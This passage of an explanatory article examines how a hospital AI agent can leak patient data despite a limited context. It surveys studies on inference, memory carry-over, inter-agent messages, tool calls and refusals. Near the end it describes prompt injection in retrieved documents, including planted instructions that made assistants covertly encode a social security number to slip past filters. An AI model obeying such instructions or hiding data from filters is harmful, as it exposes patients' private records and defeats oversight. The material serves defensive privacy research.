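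A clerk in that position may start approving requests without reading them, or she may refuse them all to get through the queue, which brings the rate of spoiled tasks back to 22%. FBI staff with audit fatigue could at least choose how often to search, but the clerk would have no control over how often the agent sends her requests.

The hospital can reduce questions by having the agent continue after a refusal and ask only if the insurer's criteria are still unmet at the end, because many refused documents will have a substitute. The agent could then list everything it still lacks in one question, with the criterion each document would satisfy. If a quarter of the 200 requests ended with a question, the clerk would answer 50 a day. She could also record which documents she keeps approving, so that someone can correct the template.

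Delays do more harm in some tasks than in others. An insurance request can usually wait until the afternoon for the clerk's answer, but a doctor with a patient in the emergency department cannot.

A smaller context does save money on the model at every step. Over 30 steps, a context of 100,000 tokens adds up to 3 million tokens of input, while one of 8,000 adds up to 240,000. Suppliers often charge less for text that a model has processed before, which narrows the difference in price. However, the saving comes from leaving out long documents, while the clerk spends most of their time on short, sensitive items.

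## How information still leaks from a limited context

Suppose the hospital's template leaves out HIV results, the gate enforces it, and the patient who finished six weeks of physiotherapy gets her scan approved. Her HIV result never enters the agent's context, but someone who follows the agent's work may still learn of it, because the items the agent is allowed to read can reveal those withheld from it. Information that the agent used properly can also end up elsewhere afterwards.

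### Permitted items that reveal withheld ones

A hospital might withhold a patient's diagnoses from an agent but let it read her list of medicines, which can reveal a diagnosis. Suppose 0.5% of patients have a certain condition, and 90% of them take a particular drug, as do 0.1% of all other patients. Among 100,000 patients, 500 have the condition and 450 of those take the drug, along with about 100 of the other 99,500. So about 450 of the 550 patients on the drug have the condition, and seeing the drug on a patient's list raises the probability that she has it from 0.5% to about 82%.

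The back-scan template avoids this inference because it returns only painkillers and steroids. Weaker clues can still get through. Suppose a clinic's name and a pattern of blood tests are each 20 times as common among patients with the condition as among others. Either clue alone raises the probability that a patient has the condition to about 9%, so a rule that checks one item at a time would allow both, but together they raise it to about 67% if they are otherwise unrelated.

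Intelligence agencies share this concern. Executive Order 13526 lets an agency classify a compilation of unclassified items if together they reveal a relationship that needs protection and that no single item reveals. An official can inspect a compiled report before anyone else reads it, but an agent combines the items itself as it works.

*Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often agents state a secret that can be pieced together from separate facts. Its 288 cases each spread a secret over several sessions with a user. In one case, a user mentions the date of an appointment in one session and its booking code in the next, and later comes across a directory entry that links the code to a counselling programme. The user then asks for something ordinary, such as a packing list for the appointment.

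In a test of six memory systems, each passed up to five stored records to the same small model. The model stated the whole secret in at least two of three attempts in 5.9% to 13.9% of cases, depending on the memory system. When the model received every session in full, the figure was 22.9%, so a smaller context reduced disclosure. But with A-Mem, a system that links related notes, the model disclosed 15 secrets that it had not disclosed when given the full history.

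They then tried five remedies on A-Mem and another system, MemGPT.

| Remedy | A-Mem: secrets disclosed | A-Mem: tasks completed | MemGPT: secrets disclosed | MemGPT: tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.9% | 20% | 11.1% | 18% |
| Privacy instruction | 13.2% | 20% | 5.9% | 21% |
| Mask personal details | 0% | 5% | 0% | 7% |
| Replace the names and codes that link records | 5.6% | 19% | 1.4% | 21% |
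| Retrieve one record instead of up to five | 0% | 13% | 0% | 16% |
| Filter the finished answer | 0% | 28% | 0.3% | 28% |

Filtering the answer looks best, partly because some tasks counted as complete only if the answer left out unrelated personal details. But the filter needs information about what the task permits, and the combined information stays in the agent's context, where it can influence later steps. Replacing the names that link pieces of information makes them harder to combine, but leads to more refusals.

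*MNC* (Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that controls the messages agents send one another. One version estimates how much easier each message makes it to guess a private fact, and blocks any message that would take the running total over a set limit. With a tight limit, agents completed 42% of tasks, and an observer who read their messages guessed the private fact 1.2 percentage points more often than from the public result alone. With a limit ten times as high, the figures were 57% and 4.8 points. A hospital could limit what the clinic's name and the blood tests reveal together in this way, but only if it had a good estimate of what each one reveals.

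### Memory carried into other tasks

An agent with long-term memory can carry a fact from a task that needed it into one that doesn't. *CIMemories* (Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2025) tested this with ten invented people, each with about 147 recorded facts. Models received all of a person's facts and wrote messages for about 46 tasks, such as applying for a loan or negotiating a lease. One message to a landlord included the suspension of the tenant's nursing licence, and another to a financial aid office included the date of a change in blood pressure medication.

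The main measure is the share of a person's facts that a model disclosed at least once where it should not have. For GPT-5, this share rose from 0.1% after one task to 9.6% after 40, and to 25.1% when the researchers ran each task five times. The share cannot fall as the model does more tasks, but it is still the right measure because a patient cannot take back a disclosure.

Models often shared information on the right subject but included too much of it. The financial aid office received about 82% of the financial facts the office needed from GPT-5, along with 14% of those GPT-5 should have withheld. A memory filter that admits "financial information" as a category would not prevent this. Stricter privacy instructions reduced disclosures but also made the messages less complete.

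The best remedy is probably to give the model fewer memories. In the experiment, adding unneeded facts while keeping the number of needed ones constant made GPT-5 disclose more but did not make its messages more complete. This supports deleting the hospital agent's notes after each request, or at least filtering them before the next one.

The exact rates should be read with some caution because GPT-5 labelled which facts were appropriate to share, though the researchers kept only the clear cases. *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026) used a different test for its main experiments because many CIMemories facts make sense only alongside others and much of the released data lacks labels. *Privacy Collapse* (2026) used CIMemories to study retrained models and warns that training a model to be more helpful can make it volunteer private memories, such as mentioning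 an inheritance dispute in a visa application. A hospital that retrains its agent should therefore repeat its privacy tests.

### Copies that outlive the permission

Restricting access to a psychiatric note does not affect copies already in summaries, search indexes and logs. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 435 works on agents that keep information between tasks, describes deletion requests that reach only some stores and deleted records that survive in material derived from them. A cached credential can also keep working after the user meant it to expire. The survey found much more research on storing and retrieving information than on removing it.

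A search index holds lists of numbers instead of text, but Lahjouji and Colaco point out that an attacker can turn those numbers back into text, and that search scores can reveal whether a particular document is in the index. An index of psychiatric notes therefore needs the same protection as the notes.

One remedy is to attach the limits to the information itself. In Xu and colleagues' system, every message carries its purpose, its recipient, an expiry time, a list of places it may go next and a rule on whether it may be stored in memory. Software outside the model checks these limits whenever an agent tries to forward, log, save or retrieve the message. A copy may have narrower limits than its source but never wider ones.

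The test used identical short messages, so only the enforcement differed. With careful wording alone, nothing could block forbidden uses, and 99.9% went through. With the attached limits, 0.4% went through, and 99.6% of legitimate messages still arrived.

These checks work only on copies the software controls, which excludes screenshots, printed letters and logs that the model's supplier keeps on its own computers. The hospital needs a contract that covers the supplier's logs. It also needs a record of which summaries and index entries came from which note, so that it can delete them together.

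### Messages between agents

A hospital may divide the back-scan request between two agents, one to plan the work and one to gather the evidence. *AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) describes a scheduling agent that sent a patient's complete medical record to another agent, then sent the user an appointment confirmation that contained no sensitive information.

One study ran 1,000 scenarios from healthcare, finance, law and business on five models, once with a single agent and once with two. Each scenario listed the information the task needed, and any other sensitive information counted as a leak.

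| Where sensitive information appeared | Single agent | Two agents |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer | 43.2% | 27.2% |
| Messages between agents | None sent | 68.8% |
| Shared memory | None used | 46.7% |
| Any of these | 43.2% | 68.9% |

The two-agent system leaked less in its final answers, but in 41.7% of runs, information leaked in an internal message or memory and not in the answer. An auditor who read only the answers would have missed about 60% of the runs with a leak. In healthcare, 62.4% of runs leaked only internally. Claude 3.5 Sonnet leaked least of the five models, with leak rates of 28.1% in messages and 3.3% in answers.

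In most of these leaks, the information stayed inside one system, so they are not breaches in the ordinary sense. The paper counts them because they break a strict reading of data minimisation and increase what an attacker or careless logging could expose. The size of the problem is uncertain. A smaller test of four agent frameworks, without attacks, found leaks in 28% to 35% of messages between agents, while ordinary scenarios in the main test leaked in about 69% of runs. The models date from 2024.

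In one comparison, a filter on the final answer cut leaks in that answer from 48% to 1% but did not reduce leaks in the messages between agents. A similar filter between the agents cut leaks in those messages from 31.5% to 2.4%, but it also lowered task completion from 78.6% to 73.9%. Most of that drop came from tasks where one agent legitimately needed the information.

Sending a result instead of the evidence can avoid some of that loss. The planning agent may need to know only that the patient "meets the six-week criterion", not what her therapy notes contain. Xu and colleagues had agents choose the least revealing message that would still let the recipient do its job. Across 600 runs, an observer's advantage in guessing the private fact fell from 33 percentage points to 3.5. The agents also completed 57% of tasks, compared with 37% when they shared everything.

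For some tasks, no short message is safe. In 400 harder cases, the same method cut exposure of forbidden information from 58% of cases to 4%, but it also cut task completion from 87% to 68%. Letting a trusted program do the private part of the work and return only the outcome raised completion to 80% and lowered exposure to 1.6%.

A message can also be safe for its recipient to see but not for the next agent in the workflow. *Judging Before Propagation* (2026) argues that a system should judge each disclosure by what the system has already revealed and where the information will go in the rest of the workflow.

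### Details sent to outside tools

Agents often send outside tools more information than the tools need. In a smaller sample of 100 scenarios per model, El Yagoubi and colleagues found that agents sent tools unneeded sensitive data in 62% to 86% of scenarios. All three models that Li and Xu tested gave a calendar event the title "Couples Counseling" with the therapist's name, and told a manager about panic attacks when the user only wanted a day off.

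ToolMinimize, Li and Xu's program for rewriting what an agent sends, is the best-tested remedy here. It reduced privacy loss by 81% to 92% on a measure that Li and Xu defined. For each sensitive item that the tool doesn't need, the program multiplies a sensitivity score from 1 to 4 by an exposure score, which runs from 0.2 for a tool on the user's own device to 1 for an outside company with no contract. In the weather example, the cancer centre's name scores 4, and its street address and postcode score 3 each, for a total of 10. Replacing all three with "New York, NY" brings the total to zero.

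Any item the program fails to detect goes out unchanged and adds nothing to this total, so the true reduction is smaller than the reported figure. The standard version caught only about 44% of direct identifiers, such as email addresses and social security numbers. Adding a name-recognition tool raised this to 74%.

The rewritten calls were valid in that they kept the form and fields each tool required, but this doesn't guarantee a useful result. In a separate test on 20 tasks, 16 produced equivalent results. The other four were map requests, and the program had removed an address the user needed.

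Free text is also hard to control. The standard version treats the body of an email as necessary and leaves it unchanged, even if it mentions a recent job loss. An optional check by a language model removed such details from every email and message tested, and added about 0.8 seconds to a call. The hospital could use that check on the agent's letter to the insurer, since the form's other fields are easier to control.

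### Permitted documents with restricted facts in them

A permitted document can contain a restricted fact, such as the mention of an HIV clinic in the physiotherapist's note. One approach is to remove the fact before the agent reads the note. *Minim* does this for computer screens. If a user asks a remote agent for help with an email while a verification code is on screen, a program on the user's computer scores each item for sensitivity and relevance to the task, and withholds the code from the agent.

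Another approach lets the model read the whole document and adjusts its answer to the person asking. *Contextual Candour* (Srivastav, Pape and colleagues, 2026) argues that a system should not have to choose between a full answer and a refusal. If an analyst and an executive both ask about a company's quarter, both can learn the revenue trend, but only the executive learns about planned acquisitions.

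They trained three models to do this. During training, another model scored each answer on how detailed it was, how sensitive it was, and whether it revealed particular facts above the reader's level. Paraphrases and rounded figures counted as leaks, but with smaller penalties than exact copies. The table shows the share of answers that revealed at least one unauthorised fact.

| Model | Business records: instructions only | Business records: trained | Clinical records: instructions only | Clinical records: trained |
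|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 47% | 6% | 58% | 10% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43% | 15% | 45% | 38% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 49% | 17% | 53% | 27% |

The trained models' answers were factually consistent with the records in 86% to 96% of cases, so the training reduced leaks without making the models useless. Most of Qwen's remaining leaks on clinical records were approximations. But the clinical results for Llama and Gemma were much weaker, and even a 10% leak rate is high for a hospital.

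This method controls what the model reveals, not what it reads. It also depends on the reader's role, which can cover far more than her current task. The researchers assumed that the system already had the reader's correct role and that other defences would handle hostile instructions. They also assumed a fixed policy, so a hospital that changed its rules might have to train the model again.

### Secrets that show in ordinary answers

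A model may write differently because of a secret it never mentions. Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026), in *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models*, gave eight models a random number to protect, then asked them for unrelated work. All eight refused direct requests for the number. The researchers trained a separate program, or decoder, on many sample answers, then used it to guess the number from new answers.

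At its best, the decoder recovered every two-digit number from Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and 82% of four-digit numbers from Opus. It recovered nothing useful from GPT-5.4 nano or Grok 4.1 Fast at four digits or more. The researchers' explanation is that a model told to protect a value avoids using it, so a digit such as 7 appearing less often than usual is a clue. A detailed confidentiality policy made the leak worse. The decoder guessed about 5% of Opus's digits correctly with a one-line instruction, which is below chance, and 64% with a long policy.

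Facts about people were harder to recover than numbers. In a test using 15 facts, such as health conditions and financial events, a trained decoder detected 14% of the facts that were present, while a model that read the text for disclosures detected 8%, both at a false alarm rate of 2.4%. An attacker also needs to study the model in advance and collect its answers, so this risk is less urgent for a hospital than others it faces. *LLMs Leak Secrets Through Unrelated Outputs* (2026) describes a related risk for models that anyone can download, where an observer can use their own copy to test which candidate secret best explains an answer.

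Keeping a secret out of the context stops this kind of leak, but a filter that searches for the secret's wording can't, because the leak doesn't contain that wording.

### Refusals that reveal a record

If the hospital's gate replies "HIV result restricted" only when a result exists, the refusal reveals that the patient has been tested. Anyone who can make the agent ask can learn this without opening the record. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that agents from different organisations can also infer information from patterns of refusals and concessions over several rounds. Checking each message separately therefore prevents only some leaks.

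There seems to be no good measure of how much information refusals alone leak. Xu and colleagues included an attacker that also watched for failures and signs that an agent had reached its budget, but the 3.5-point figure is the highest score among five attackers with different methods, so it doesn't isolate the effect of refusals.

The gate could give the same reply, such as "no result available", whether or not a test exists. The agent might then tell the insurer that the patient was never tested, which could be false. It would be safer for the gate to reply "restricted results, if any, require a clerk" for every patient. This reveals nothing about the individual, although the clerk will spend time on patients who have no such results.

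### Hostile instructions in retrieved text

A referral letter or web page can contain instructions for an agent to send patient data somewhere. Security researchers call this prompt injection. The model cannot reliably distinguish these instructions from its real ones. The hospital can't avoid the risk by refusing outside documents, because the insurer may require them.

El Yagoubi and colleagues report that about 80% of 1,983 runs with an attack leaked at least one sensitive field. The attacks account for only part of this leakage, because about 69% of runs without an attack also leaked something between the agents.

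Fairoze and colleagues provide clearer evidence. They used planted instructions to make a personal assistant hide its user's social security number in harmless-looking output, where a filter looking for nine digits would have found nothing. Judging by their figures, they recovered all nine digits in about 74% of trials with Claude Opus 4.6 and 41% with Gemini 3.1 Pro. Asking for the number directly never worked with either model.

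The best defence is information-flow control, because it works even if the model does not detect the attack. Context scoping limits what an attacker can still steal, because the agent cannot leak a social security number it never received.

### What context scoping changes for the two patients

Context scoping helps most with information the task doesn't need. It protects the HIV result of a patient who has finished physiotherapy, because the agent has no need to see it. When a patient has a fever, the agent needs her HIV result and is right to read it, so scoping doesn't protect it.

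| Route | HIV result withheld | HIV result needed |
|---|---|---|
| Inference from permitted items | Narrower, if the template also leaves out telling items such as HIV drugs | Untouched, since the agent already has the result |
| Memory and copies | Closed for the result itself | Untouched |
| Messages and tool calls | Closed for the result itself | Untouched |
| Facts inside permitted documents | Untouched | Untouched |
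| Clues in ordinary answers | Closed, unless another document gives the result away | Untouched |
| Refusals | Wider, because withholding creates them | Avoided if the gate allows the request |
| Hostile instructions | The attack can still succeed, but finds less | The attack can reach the result |

For the feverish patient, the hospital has to rely on controls that apply after the agent has read her result. The most useful are probably limiting where the agent can send it, filtering the agent's messages and tool calls, and deleting the agent's notes promptly. Her result will still be in the insurer's file, where the hospital can't delete it.
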